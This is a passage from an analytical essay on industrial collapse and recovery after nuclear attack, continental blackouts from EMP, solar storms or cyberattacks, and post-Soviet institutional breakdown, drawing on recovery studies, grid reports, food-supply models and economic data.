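| A few months to a year | Lower than with no added shortage |
| A year and a half | Stayed at about a quarter of its old level |
| Three years | Stayed at about a tenth of its old level |

Sastry and colleagues thought a year and a half was the shortest delay they could justify. They concluded that an attack on energy could reduce survivors to "near-medieval levels of existence for decades".

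Much of the gap between the two refinery studies comes from how much refining capacity they assume survives. A country with a third of its refineries left could probably keep farm machinery and freight trains running if it stopped most private driving, but a country with 5 percent could not. Sastry and colleagues doubted that cutting passenger travel would help much, because they estimated that it used under 30 percent of transport fuel. That estimate looks too low for a country so dependent on private cars, and it makes a moderate loss of refining seem worse than it would be.

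The death toll also depends on people staying where they are. Sastry and colleagues expected that many would migrate to farmland and work it by hand, so fewer would starve but output would settle at a much lower level. Some of their assumptions were optimistic. The model left out fallout and electromagnetic pulses, and the main runs assumed that survivors would work as willingly as before. When they assumed even a mild fall in public confidence, output stayed at about a quarter of its old level for twenty years.

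A 1982 paper from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, also argued that planners had greatly understated the damage to an industrial society. It criticized them for debating mostly the numbers of warheads and rarely the consequences of using them.

### The official view

Government planners thought the outcome depended on the targets. In a 1978 study, the Federal Preparedness Agency considered two attacks of 1,200 weapons each. It judged that the country could produce enough to survive after the one aimed mainly at military sites, provided no severe epidemic broke out. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that the economy would remain viable after an attack on military targets alone.

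The agency's second hypothetical attack fell mainly on civilian targets. Total supply in the first full year of recovery was still nearly five times the minimum final demand, but medicines, turbines, transformers, telephone equipment, broadcasting equipment and locomotives were in short supply. Because of the shortages in those few industries, the agency thought it very unlikely that the nation could avoid every pitfall and survive.

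Officials and their contractors tended to answer the pessimists by pointing to better planning. *Recovery from Nuclear Attack* listed economic breakdown among the obstacles, along with epidemics, late effects of radiation and failures in basic supplies. Greene, Stokley and Christian wrote in 1979 that the main open questions concerned management, because enough physical resources would survive. That year Gary Hill and Peter Gardiner built a small model of Winter's race and ran it for 24 simulated months. The same surviving plant could lead to recovery or collapse, depending on policies such as how quickly managers found and retrained workers. Hill and Gardiner designed the model to see whether both outcomes were possible, so its results are little evidence of which is more likely.

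Sastry and colleagues thought planning would be futile against a determined enemy. The attacks in their study were so small that the Soviet Union could have answered any new civil defence programme by adding a few more weapons. This objection is strong if the enemy wants to wreck the economy, but much weaker if it is aiming at missile silos.

### Whether people could replace what was missing

The optimists expected people to improvise. In 1968 an analyst named Pearsall designed hypothetical attacks to create bottlenecks in particular industries, and concluded that survivors could get round them by using other suppliers, substitute materials and more manual labour. Lloyd Addington pointed out that the Allies had worked 56-hour weeks in the Second World War and employed more women and teenagers. On that basis, the United States could reach about 90 percent of its former labour effort even after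 a very damaging attack.

Most of these studies used input-output tables, which Bloomberg's economists later used for Taiwan. The tables make recovery look too hard by allowing no substitution between industries, and too easy by treating all the plants within an industry as interchangeable. A 1977 study of aluminium found that the official tables, even with 367 sectors, left out some necessary supplies, including the heat-resistant brick that lines furnaces. Other inputs looked unimportant because they cost little, yet had no suitable substitute.

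Sastry and colleagues went through the possible replacements for oil one by one:

- Power stations could switch from oil to gas in about six weeks, and factories to other fuels in about six months. Together with extra coal and nuclear power, this would save about 4 percent of oil use.
- Miners used oil products for about half of the energy that went into digging coal, and more oil to move it.
- Synthetic oil from coal or shale would still need refining.
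- Alcohol from crops would need converted engines and land that people might want for food.

They also feared a point of no return. People need fuel to extract and move more fuel, so if too little is left, they cannot use even full oil fields and coal seams. India had a mild version of this in 1979, when power cuts reduced coal output and the coal shortage then reduced the power supply. India's economy did not collapse, but unlike a bombed country, it still had all its power stations and mines.

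The country would most lack the means to refine crude oil, so a quick way to refine it might help more than any of these replacements. A 1980 study by Miller and Stratton in Hill's review recommended a simple emergency unit for making diesel from crude. It would need far less steel and skill than a full refinery, and diesel is the fuel that tractors, trucks and trains need most. If engineers could build enough of these units within a few months, the MIT team's worst cases would be much less likely. But they would still have to find pumps, pipes and crude oil in a country without working pipelines.

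### Money, ownership and government

Surviving factories are of little use if nobody knows who owns them or what their products are worth. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that prices would become uncertain, contracts would become unclear and people would partly resort to barter. It added that after an all-out attack, owners might hide their supplies for fear that the government would seize them, and the government would then not know what the country had left.

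The older models assumed that a bombed economy would still have what Hill called "a viable medium of exchange", as well as property rights, working courts and a reason to earn a profit. The MIT team made much the same assumptions, but admitted that it was unrealistic to expect banks and their records to survive intact.

David Peterson and colleagues, who built the first version of FEMA's model, had tried to include some of these influences in 1980. Their simulated economy quickly returned to its old growth rate after losing 10 percent of its resources, but after losing 50 percent it stagnated at about a third of its potential because discouraged people worked less. When they held public confidence at its normal level, the same loss did not cause stagnation. Letting industry borrow more also restored growth, though at a slower rate than before the attack. They thought stagnation became a danger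 somewhere between 25 and 50 percent destruction. That range is largely a judgment, because there are no data from any country on how public confidence changes after such losses.

One remedy was for the government to direct the whole economy. Dresch designed a national production schedule that would have relied on information from 509 regional institutions, but abandoned it as too unwieldy for the early months, when investment decisions could not wait. Hill agreed that no surviving government would know enough about each factory's stocks and possible substitutes, and favoured markets with a new currency. The government would print the notes in advance and exchange them for old money at a rate that matched the smaller supply of goods. Winter had suggested that the government could also publish advisory prices or guarantee the prices of a few essentials, so that people would know what was worth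 producing.

Hill seems right that planners could not run every factory. But a market needs people to trust the new currency and the courts, and the government would probably still have to make a few decisions, such as who gets the last diesel. The rationing that the Office of Technology Assessment described would be easier to run than a plan for the whole economy.

### Germany and Japan after 1945

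Optimists about recovery could cite historical evidence. Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, expected a period of privation after a nuclear war but saw no reason in the historical record to be pessimistic about eventual recovery. Studies of local disasters, including the 1964 Alaska earthquake and several American tornadoes, mostly found no lasting damage to the local economy. In Alaska, outside help kept housing and food prices from rising.

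West Germany is the best-documented case of recovery on a national scale, and the first three years after the war went badly. The occupying powers kept the Nazi government's price controls, so prices in 1948 were close to those of 1936. Firms could not cover their costs at those prices and produced little. People had plenty of money but almost nothing to buy, so they had little reason to work for wages, and many bartered. In June 1948 the authorities replaced the currency, lifted most of the controls and revised the taxes, and production then rose sharply.

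German factories, workers and railways were much the same in July 1948 as in May, which is strong evidence that money and prices can hold back an economy with usable factories. Hill cautions that other changes, such as the easing of restrictive Allied policies, may have contributed. Japan also had inflation and shortages after its defeat, and a balanced budget and fixed exchange rate in 1949 helped end the inflation.

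West Germany and Japan had outside help after the Second World War that the survivors of a large nuclear war might not get. The United States shipped them food and raw materials, and from 1948 the Marshall Plan helped pay for West Germany's imports. From 1950, American orders for the Korean War gave Japanese industry a large new market. Much of Germany's machinery had also survived the bombing, so many of the repairs were to roofs, railways and bridges, which local crews could fix with ordinary materials.

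The atomic bombings are a closer match in weapons but not in scale. According to *End time economics*, Hiroshima and Nagasaki each took about ten years to regain their former populations, with the rest of Japan to supply them. *Social Effects of Nuclear War*, an early study of attacks of 1,000 to 2,000 megatons on American cities, found no reasonable parallel in how Germany and the Soviet Union had recovered.

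The post-war record is therefore good evidence that people rebuild quickly when they have food, a sound currency and somebody to buy from, but much weaker evidence of how a country would do if it had to find all three by itself. After a war between the United States and Russia, countries in the southern hemisphere might be able to send some help, but they would have lost customers and suppliers too, and might be short of food if soot had darkened the sky.

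### What has changed since the studies

Sastry and colleagues noted that companies were already keeping smaller stocks in 1987 because they could rely on quick deliveries. Supply chains have since become longer and more international. In Winter's terms, a company with two weeks of parts has a smaller *S* than one with three months of them, so it has less time to find another supplier. A modern factory may also depend on suppliers on several continents, and its own government cannot order them to resume work.

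The United States also has fewer and larger refineries than it did in the 1980s, so an attacker would need fewer weapons to destroy the same share of refining capacity.

The effect of computerised records is harder to judge. In June 1948 West Germans collected their first new marks in cash from clerks who worked on paper. Today most bank balances, land titles and engineering drawings are on computers. Copies in distant data centres could survive an attack that would have burned a paper archive, which would reduce the confusion over ownership that the Office of Technology Assessment feared. But people can read them only if electricity, networks and the right software are working. If electronic payments were down for months, people would have only barter and whatever cash they held.

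The change in control equipment may matter most for the argument about chips. In 1975 Van Horn and Crain warned that American industry was replacing pneumatic controls, which run on compressed air, with electronic ones. Factories made the electronic parts in only a few regions, and electronic controls were more vulnerable to a nuclear attack. Hill named control equipment and transport as the two industries that most needed further study.

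Since then, electronic control has become normal in refineries, power stations and food plants. A repair crew might replace a refinery's pipes and still be unable to run it safely without new controllers. If the only factories making them were in enemy territory, the crew would have to build manual controls or strip parts from a plant beyond repair, and either could take longer than the food lasted. The chip shortage would be a small part of the war's damage, but it could delay the refinery's reopening from six months to nine.

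## Loss of electricity across a continent or the world

If the power stayed off across a continent, industry would stop even where the factories were undamaged. Pumps, refineries and freight yards would shut down within hours or days, and people would have to live on the food already within reach. Denkenberger and colleagues name three events that could directly cause such a failure: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, an extreme solar storm and a coordinated cyberattack. Experts disagree about how much equipment each would destroy, and the extent of the damage largely determines whether the power comes back in days or in a year.

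### Restarting a dead grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, attributes the blackout to a rapid rise in voltage. Voltage rises when a grid has too much reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields and does no useful work. Many Spanish solar and wind plants could not adjust their reactive power as the voltage rose, and some conventional plants absorbed less than they should have. Operators had to manually connect the equipment that lowers voltage. Generators producing about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within 20 seconds, which pushed the voltage higher still.

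Most power stations cannot start by themselves, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity. After a total blackout, operators rely on a few "black-start" stations, often hydroelectric ones, that can start without outside power. One of these stations sends power along a line to start a bigger station, and operators then reconnect customers in small blocks, matching supply to demand at every step. If a block draws too much power, the frequency drops, the generators disconnect and the operators have to begin again. They usually build several small live grids, called islands, and then join them.

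ENTSO-E (2025) published a preliminary chronology of the restart.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:44 | A first line from France to Spain is live again |
| 13:04 | The link from Morocco to Spain is live again |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydro stations begin black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start stations start, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | A first line from Spain to Portugal is live again |
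| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |

By 7:00, Spain had restored 99.95 percent of demand, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), the country's grid operator.

The recovery was quick partly because France and Morocco still had power, and crews did not have to replace large equipment before starting. Spain had a live French line eleven minutes after the collapse, whereas Portugal, whose only neighbour had also lost power, waited more than three and a half hours for its first station. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports that some black-start units failed to start and several distribution companies had trouble communicating with major grid users. The panel's co-chair, Klaus Kaschnitz, called the recovery "quite rapid", but wanted more tests of black-start stations and telephone networks that would last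 at least 24 hours in a widespread outage (ECO News, *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*).

Twenty-four hours would not be nearly enough if the whole continent were dark. Crews need to talk to one another to restart the grid, and their telephones run on batteries or on generators that need fuel deliveries. Substations have similar needs. Of the 41 American substations covered by the Department of Homeland Security's *Sector Resilience Report* (2014), 59 percent needed outside power for their own operations, 62 percent needed communications and 77 percent needed computer systems. The sample is small, but a substation that needs outside power is a poor place to begin restarting the grid.

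The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC) interviewed dozens of senior leaders and experts about a blackout lasting weeks or months. Its report, *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*, concludes that such an event would overwhelm existing national plans.

### Large transformers

Transformers raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers. The largest weigh hundreds of tonnes. The National Research Council's *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (2012) notes that a large city substation can often lose one or two transformers at peak demand and keep working, but that a well-planned attack could disable more than that. It also notes that the largest units are hard to move, can take years to replace, and now mostly come from abroad.

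Losing a few transformers is manageable. In 2013 gunfire disabled 17 at a substation that served Silicon Valley, and repairs took about a month, according to Denkenberger and colleagues. A much larger loss would create a backlog of orders. If a disaster burned out 300 large transformers and the surviving factories could build 100 a year, the last customer would wait three years for a replacement, even if the factories had power, copper and steel.

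During the three years, engineers could move surviving transformers to the most important sites and give each district power for a few hours a day. A grid missing a fifth of its transformers could therefore still deliver a substantial amount of electricity. But planning on this would require knowing how many transformers would burn out, and estimates of the damage from electromagnetic pulses and solar storms differ most on that number.

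### What an electromagnetic pulse does

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere sends out a pulse of radiation that can reach the ground as far as the horizon, though its blast kills nobody directly. From a height of 400 kilometres the horizon is about 2,200 kilometres away, so one explosion could affect most of a continent, with weaker effects towards the edges. In slides from its study of the threat, the Electric Power Research Institute, which American utilities support, divides the pulse into three parts (EPRI, 2019).

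| Part | Greatest strength on the ground | Possible effects |
|---|---|---|
| E1, rising within billionths of a second | 50,000 volts per metre | Damage to electronics; sparks across the insulation of power lines |
| E2, which follows | 100 volts per metre | Like a nearby lightning strike; no effect expected on transmission |
| E3, the slow final part | Tens of volts per kilometre | Voltage collapse; possible damage to transformers |

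E3 is much weaker than E1, but it acts along the whole length of a power line. A field of 20 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line adds up to 4,000 volts. If the loop through the line, the transformers and the ground had a resistance of 8 ohms, 500 amps would flow. This current hardly changes direction, while transformers are designed for current that reverses 100 or 120 times a second. It magnetises the iron core so strongly in one direction that, for part of each cycle, the core can hardly be magnetised any further. According to a later EPRI study, the transformer then draws much more reactive power, its windings and metal parts heat up, and it distorts the current in the rest of the grid. The extra demand for reactive power lowers the voltage, whereas in Spain the voltage rose.

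A quick voltage collapse may protect the transformers. Most of the heating comes from the grid's own power flowing through a saturated core, so that heating stops when the grid loses power. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues similarly note in *No Place to Hide?* (2026) that a grid is much less likely to be damaged if operators have switched it off. A blackout over half a continent could then mean a long restart but few burnt-out transformers.

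### The dispute over the worst case

The commission that the US Congress set up to assess the threat from electromagnetic pulses (EMP) takes the gloomiest view. Mabee (2018), in a filing to the federal energy regulator, quotes its argument that the United States had fewer than 60 million people in the 1800s, many with the skills and tools to live without modern infrastructure. The commission thought that a long blackout today could kill a large fraction of Americans through hunger, disease and social collapse. Its *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) also cites North Korea's claim in September 2017 to have a thermonuclear weapon that it could explode at high altitude. The commissioners acknowledged that they could not complete all the work Congress had asked for.

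EPRI's engineers spent three years testing equipment and running computer models, using pulse scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. In their models of E3 alone, voltage could collapse across several states or more, but no scenario brought down the whole national grid. EPRI also found that E1 could damage electronics. It concluded that the evidence does not support fears of a national blackout lasting many months or years, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

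The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry experts, argued in its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) that the country would not get effective protection if policymakers relied on EPRI's methods and conclusions. Nearly 200 people attended the summit where the review began, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019).

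EPRI's work is the best evidence on the high-voltage network because it includes laboratory tests of equipment. Utilities would have to pay for much of any protection, so it would be good for a group outside the industry to repeat the tests. The larger gap is that the project looked only at transmission, whereas a pulse "would hit everything", as Randy Horton, who worked on it, said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*. Power stations, gas pipelines, telephone exchanges and water pumps all have electronic controls, and the grid cannot restart without some of these systems.

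The commission's estimate of deaths depends on a blackout that lasts for many months. EPRI's findings make such a long blackout look less likely but do not rule it out. The restart could plausibly take from days in lightly affected areas to many months where crews have to replace controllers in hundreds of plants.

One calculation puts the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon at about 1.3 percent a year. The chance of a pulse over a continent must be well below that, because most uses of a nuclear weapon would not involve one. Countries with no nuclear-armed enemies are unlikely targets, though Jehn and colleagues point out that a pulse over a small country could also reach its neighbors. A worldwide failure would take several explosions over different continents, probably as part of a nuclear war that was also destroying cities.

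### Extreme solar storms

The sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas, called a coronal mass ejection. If the cloud reaches Earth with its magnetic field pointing south, it disturbs Earth's own field and drives currents through long power lines, much as E3 does. If the field points north, the cloud has little effect. *Short-term Variability of the Sun–Earth System*, a 2015 review, describes a very fast cloud that reached Earth but caused hardly any disturbance because its field pointed north.

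Researchers measure geomagnetic storms with the Dst index, the hourly average disturbance of Earth's magnetic field near the equator, in nanoteslas (nT). More negative values mean stronger storms. A storm in March 1989 reached −589 nT and blacked out the Canadian province of Quebec for about nine hours. The standard example of a stronger storm is the Carrington event of 1859, which damaged telegraph lines and produced auroras visible from Cuba. The cloud of solar plasma that caused it took about 17.5 hours to reach Earth, long enough for a modern grid operator to prepare.

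Estimates of the damage from another such storm vary widely. Denkenberger and colleagues think it could disable electrical systems at high latitudes, which have perhaps 10 percent of the world's electricity and industry. Jehn and colleagues report estimates ranging from a large but manageable disruption to the destruction of 10 to 15 percent of the world economy. They list Canada, the United States, Britain, Ireland, Scandinavia, the Baltic states, northern Germany, Russia and New Zealand among the most exposed places. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, a review of the economics, finds little dispute that a long blackout would be disastrous. But it cites work by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, that questions whether storms could cause one.

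The main difference between a solar storm and a pulse is that a storm gives warning. Space-weather forecasters could alert grid operators hours ahead, giving them time to reduce loads or switch off vulnerable lines. But operators would have to be willing to black out millions of customers based on a forecast, and the direction of the solar cloud's magnetic field is hard to know until shortly before it arrives.

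### How often extreme storms occur

Nobody has measured a storm of Carrington's size with modern instruments, so researchers estimate how often one occurs by extrapolating from weaker storms. *Occurrence rate of extreme magnetic storms* (Yermolaev, Lodkina and colleagues, 2012) uses storms from 1976 to 2000. *Solar extreme events* (2015) compares two other estimates, one of them by Pete Riley, that differ by a factor of four despite using essentially the same information. *Short term Variability of the Sun Earth System* (2015) cites another estimate by Ryuho Kataoka. *The Sun and Space Weather* (2022) treats the 1989 storm as a once-in-a-century event and Carrington as far rarer.

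The table shows the estimates on one scale, the chance *p* of at least one storm in ten years. An average wait of *T* years converts to *p* = 1 − exp(−10/*T*).

| Estimate for a Carrington-sized storm | Chance in ten years | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Riley | 12% | about 80 years |
| Kataoka | 4–6% | about 160–245 years |
| Independent estimate set against Riley's | 3% | about 330 years |
| Yermolaev and colleagues | 2% | about 500 years |
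| *The Sun and Space Weather* | 1% | about 1,000 years |

The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree about how much rarer the largest storms are than the ones they have observed. A power law predicts more very large storms than an exponential curve does. *Extreme solar events* (2022) estimates a once-in-1,000-years storm at −1,470 nT using a power law and −845 nT using an exponential. The size of the 1859 Carrington storm is just as uncertain, with estimates from about −850 to −1,760 nT. If it was close to −850 nT, storms of that size are more common but less severe.

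Storms may also have a maximum strength. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* (2024) applies extreme value statistics to data from 1957–2014 and finds a limit of about −851 nT, close to the low estimate for the 1859 storm. However, 58 years is a short record for inferring such a limit, and physical arguments give a much more extreme one of −2,000 to −2,500 nT.

Tree rings show that particles from the sun struck Earth far more intensely in the year 774 than at any time since instrumental measurements began. Denkenberger and colleagues infer from such evidence that two storms in the last 2,000 years were much stronger than the Carrington storm. But tree rings record only the particles, and the currents in transformers come from disturbances of Earth's magnetic field. The same eruption often causes both, but a strong burst of particles does not always come with an equally strong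 magnetic disturbance.

Flares, the bursts of light and X-rays from the sun, can occur without a cloud that hits Earth, as in July 2012, when an extreme eruption missed the planet. Elvidge and Angling (2016), in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Determining the Probability of Carrington-Like Solar Flares*, expect a flare like Carrington's about once a century.

*Solar extreme events* argues that the very largest eruptions are rarer than a straight power law predicts. Riley's 12 percent therefore looks high, and roughly 2 to 5 percent per decade seems fair. The chance of a blackout lasting months is lower still, because many Carrington-sized storms might cause only a short one.

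### Cyberattacks

Attackers who got into the control systems of many electricity companies could disconnect lines and stations, and lock out the staff who would reconnect them. The Stuxnet worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges, showed that malicious software can also break machinery. The main dispute is whether anyone could do this to large generators and transformers in many places at once. Companies use different equipment and software, so an attack that worked on one might fail on another.

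The best-known power cut caused by a computer virus happened in Ukraine. Jehn and colleagues report that Ukrainian operators were able to return the grid to manual control. This partly supports the laboratory worker in the Hacker News thread who thought people could balance a grid by hand, but Ukraine could do so because its equipment was old. Newer grids often lack manual controls, and their reliance on chips adds to the difficulty.

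Nobody has a usable figure for the chance of a continental cyberattack, because none has happened. US officials responded to about 200 cyber incidents in 2012, 41 percent of them involving the electrical grid. These figures show that attempts are common but are almost no help in estimating how often a very large one would succeed. The usual assumption is that recovery would take weeks or a few months, because the heavy equipment would probably survive.

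### From blackout to hunger

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) is a first attempt to calculate how food supplies would shrink as a blackout went on. Its system-dynamics model tracks stocks and flows over time, and how they affect each other, across five kinds of infrastructure: the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the human workforce. For example, a shortage of diesel can stop food deliveries, and workers without food stop coming to work, which delays everything else.

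The researchers tested the model on the blackouts that struck Venezuela in 2019 and found that it predicted their effects well. They then applied it to two American disasters:

- A severe cyberattack, with the grid recovering in weeks or months, causes large falls in food consumption. There would probably still be enough calories for everyone if people shared the food fairly.
- A pulse that affects most of the continental United States, with a recovery that takes a year, could lead to famine.

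An invented example shows why the length of a blackout matters. Suppose a country has stored enough food for 100 days of normal eating, and farms and trucks can still deliver 40 percent of what people normally eat. If people ate as usual, the other 60 percent would come from the stores, which would last 100/0.6, or 167 days. If everyone cut down to 70 percent, the stores would last 100/0.3, or 333 days. In both cases the country would get through a three-month blackout but would run out of stored food within a year.

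Venezuela is a limited test of the model because its blackouts were much shorter than a year, the rest of the world still had power, and many households were already used to shortages. The model may be accurate for the first weeks of a blackout but inaccurate for the sixth month, when people have moved away or started taking food by force. The condition that people share fairly is also hard to meet, since the first days of a blackout would probably bring panic buying.

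The model assumes a year-long recovery, which looks pessimistic given EPRI's findings. A recovery that slow would be far worse than a chip shortage, because a country's food would run out much sooner than its computers.

### Crops without industry

After a longer or wider failure, farmers would have to grow food without new fertiliser, pesticides or fuel. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf and colleagues estimate how much less they would harvest. They divided the world's farmland into small cells and fitted a statistical model of yields in each:

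ln(*y*) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

Here *y* is the expected yield, each *x* is an input or a feature of the place (nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate, soil) and each β measures how strongly that factor affects the yield. Because the formula gives the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. For wheat, going from the highest nitrogen use to none cuts the yield by 45 percent, and doing the same with pesticides cuts it by 39 percent. Losing both leaves 0.55 × 0.61, or about a third, of the original yield.

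The first phase covers the year after the disaster, when farmers still have stocks. The diesel above ground is enough to run the world's farm machinery for about a year. Leftover nitrogen fertiliser amounts to 12 percent of normal use (14.5 million tonnes out of 118.8 million), and the researchers assume a similar share for pesticides. Irrigation that depends on electric or diesel pumps stops at once.

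In the second phase, the stocks have run out. Cattle pull the ploughs, with one animal for every 5 hectares, and their manure is the only added nitrogen. Each animal supplies about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, or about 8 kilograms per hectare, a small fraction of what an intensive wheat farm uses.

| Fall in yield | First year | Once stocks are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
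| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybean yields fall little at first because the plants fix their own nitrogen from the air, but yields drop later because of the loss of machinery. In Africa, where many farmers already use few inputs, yields fall by about 26 percent on average over the two phases. In North America and Oceania, they fall by about 30 percent in the first year and almost 48 percent afterwards. In parts of Central Europe, the loss reaches 75 percent.

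One weakness of these figures is that they come from comparing places that use many inputs with places that use few. Farmers who have always worked without tractors have suitable tools, seeds and animals, whereas a French or American farmer would have to find trained oxen within a year. The model also predicts that rice would yield over 10 percent more without pesticides, which is hard to believe and suggests that some of its estimated effects have other causes. Moersdorf and colleagues also assume that transport still works well enough to carry supplies to farms and food to people. On the other hand, they leave out ways farmers could adapt, such as planting different crops.

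### Whether everyone could still eat

A harvest half the usual size could feed more than half of humanity, because people now feed a large part of their crops to animals, turn some into fuel and throw some away. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) calculate that stopping much of this, planting more legumes and burning wood from landfills for its phosphorus and potassium could feed everyone without industry. They add that planting more land, fishing from wind-powered ships and extracting calories from crop residues could feed the world several times over.

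A rough calculation supports the basic claim, but with little margin. Denkenberger and colleagues put pre-industrial yields at about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare per year. On the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, that would produce about 2 billion tonnes. At 4,000 kilocalories per kilogram, it would give each of 8.2 billion people around 2,600 kilocalories a day. People need about 2,100, which would leave about a fifth of the food to cover seed, spoilage and feed for working animals, and pre-industrial farmers lost more than that in many years.

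The food would also be in the wrong places. Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Non Food Needs if Industry is Disabled*, suggest moving people to the food, and find this possible even in the worst case if shipbuilders refit existing ships with sails. They also examine water treatment, heating and inland transport, and conclude that nearly everyone could have these needs met in the short and medium term.

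Both papers show what is physically possible rather than what would happen. Denkenberger and colleagues concede that many of the methods exist only in theory and that perhaps a few thousand people know about them. Their conclusion that the world could avoid famine is therefore compatible with the famine in the American model, which describes an unprepared country. Timing is the harder problem. If the power failed in October, northern farmers could not harvest their extra potatoes and beans until the following summer, by which time most cities would have eaten their stored food.

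## Breakdown of institutions and workforce without physical destruction

A factory can lose its capacity without anyone damaging it. If customers cannot pay and courts do not enforce payment, suppliers stop delivering and the production line runs out of parts. Managers put off repairs to save money, and the best workers leave for jobs that still pay. Eventually the people who know how to run the line retire or die, and a new owner has the machines but nobody who can explain how to run them. Missed payments can stop a line within weeks, but the know-how usually takes decades to disappear, so a short breakdown may do little permanent harm.

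The Hacker News user vardump imagined chipmaking fading over centuries, but in the former Soviet Union whole industries withered in a few years.

### The former Soviet republics

The Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, and most of its republics joined a loose association called the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS). *A Retrospective Analysis of the Economic Development of Countries of the Commonwealth* (Ivanov and Khomenko, 2009) compiles the association's official statistics, which show that investment in new plant fell even further than output, to 32 percent of its 1990 level by 1995.

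| Industrial output (1990 = 100) | 1995 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan | 99.8 | 252 |
| Belarus | 61 | 206 |
| Ukraine | 52 | 107 |
| Russia | 50 | 77 |
| Kazakhstan | 48 | 106 |
| Moldova | 45 | 55 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 27 | 47 |
| Georgia | 14 | 28 (in 2005) |
| CIS as a whole | 51 | 88 |

Georgia also had wars in the 1990s, so some of its loss came from physical destruction. Nearly all of Russia's factories remained intact, but their output still fell by half.

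Output probably fell less than official figures show. Soviet managers had inflated their reports to earn bonuses, which made the starting point too high, and new private firms hid much of their output. *The Myth of Output Collapse after Communism* (Carnegie Endowment, 2000) notes that many comparisons start in 1989, when the Soviet economy was still under communist rule, and calculates that starting in 1991 removes a loss averaging 5 percent of 1989 GDP. One study that allowed for unofficial activity still found that GDP across the former Soviet Union fell by 35 percent between 1989 and 1994.

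Russia's death rate rose from about 1 percent a year in the 1980s to more than 1.5 percent in 1994, or over 700,000 extra deaths a year, according to Inter Press Service's *Post-Soviet Russian economic collapse* (2017). But there was no famine. Ivanov and Khomenko's food tables show that the average Russian ate 55 kilograms of meat in 1995, down from 75 in 1990, but slightly more bread and about a sixth more potatoes. Farms kept working well enough to feed people, and foreign countries were still willing to sell food.

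### Why the suppliers stopped

Soviet planners often gave a factory a single supplier for an important part and ordered that supplier to deliver. When central planning ended, these factories had to bargain with suppliers that had no competitors. *Disorganization* (Blanchard and Kremer, 1997) shows how such bargaining can stop production even when everyone would gain from continuing.

Suppose a product must pass through *n* firms and sells for $100 at the end. Half-finished goods are worth nothing to anyone else, and firms cannot rely on contracts to fix prices in advance. The last firm therefore bargains with the one before it, which has already spent its money, and they split the $100 equally. The firm before that can expect half of $50, and the amount halves again at each earlier step. The first firm, which processes the raw material, can expect only $100 × (1/2)^*n*, or about $3 if there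 are five firms.

If the owner of the raw material can sell it abroad for $4, the first processor cannot afford to match that price, so the whole chain stops and the $100 product is never made. Binding contracts would have solved the problem, but Russian courts enforced contracts weakly, and many firms were so close to bankruptcy that they had nothing a court could seize.

Blanchard and Kremer's other example has a factory that needs four suppliers, each with a private alternative worth between nothing and $1. If all four deliver, the factory makes $4 of goods. It does not know what the alternatives are worth, so it offers each supplier 80 cents, the price that maximizes its expected profit. The chance that all four accept is 0.8^4, or 41 percent. Counting what the suppliers earn elsewhere when the deal fails, expected output is about 75 percent of what it could have been.

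The researchers tested the idea with data on 159 goods in nine countries, measuring each good's complexity by how many different inputs it needed. Output fell more for more complex goods, but the effect was modest. Output of the average good fell by 46 percent, and goods one standard deviation more complex than average lost a further 3 to 8 percentage points. *Extending the economics of disorganization* repeated the test for Ukraine and Kazakhstan and also found that output fell more where domestic supply chains were longer and more complex.

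Surveys of Russian firms suggest that the shortages were worst at the start. In 1991, 82 percent of firms said that a lack of materials limited their production, though price controls caused part of the shortage. The share fell to 46 percent in 1992 and 19 percent in 1994, by which time firms complained more of weak demand and lack of money. Russian factories lost 18 percent of their working hours to complete stoppages in 1994. Lack of materials accounted for about a third of those lost hours, and lack of customers for about half.

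Firms that lacked money turned to barter. In *Disorganization and Financial Collapse*, Marin and Schnitzer studied 165 barter deals in Ukraine in 1997 and argue that barter helped firms trade when lenders could not enforce debts, because the goods served as security. But barter is an awkward way to supply an industry that needs hundreds of inputs.

Economists disagree about how much of the slump to blame on institutions. *The Nature of the Depression in the Former Soviet Union* (Leijonhufvud, 1993) describes an economy whose command system had stopped working before the minimum institutions for a private market existed. Inter Press Service also lists the excessive size of the Soviet arms industry and poor economic policy among the causes, but says the greater collapse of state institutions helps explain the severity of the slump. Belarus and Uzbekistan kept more of the old state control than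 Russia did, and their industrial output fell less. That fits Blanchard and Kremer's argument that a government which can still compel deliveries limits the damage, although Uzbekistan also had cotton and gas to sell, and its official figures may understate the fall.

### What came back and what did not

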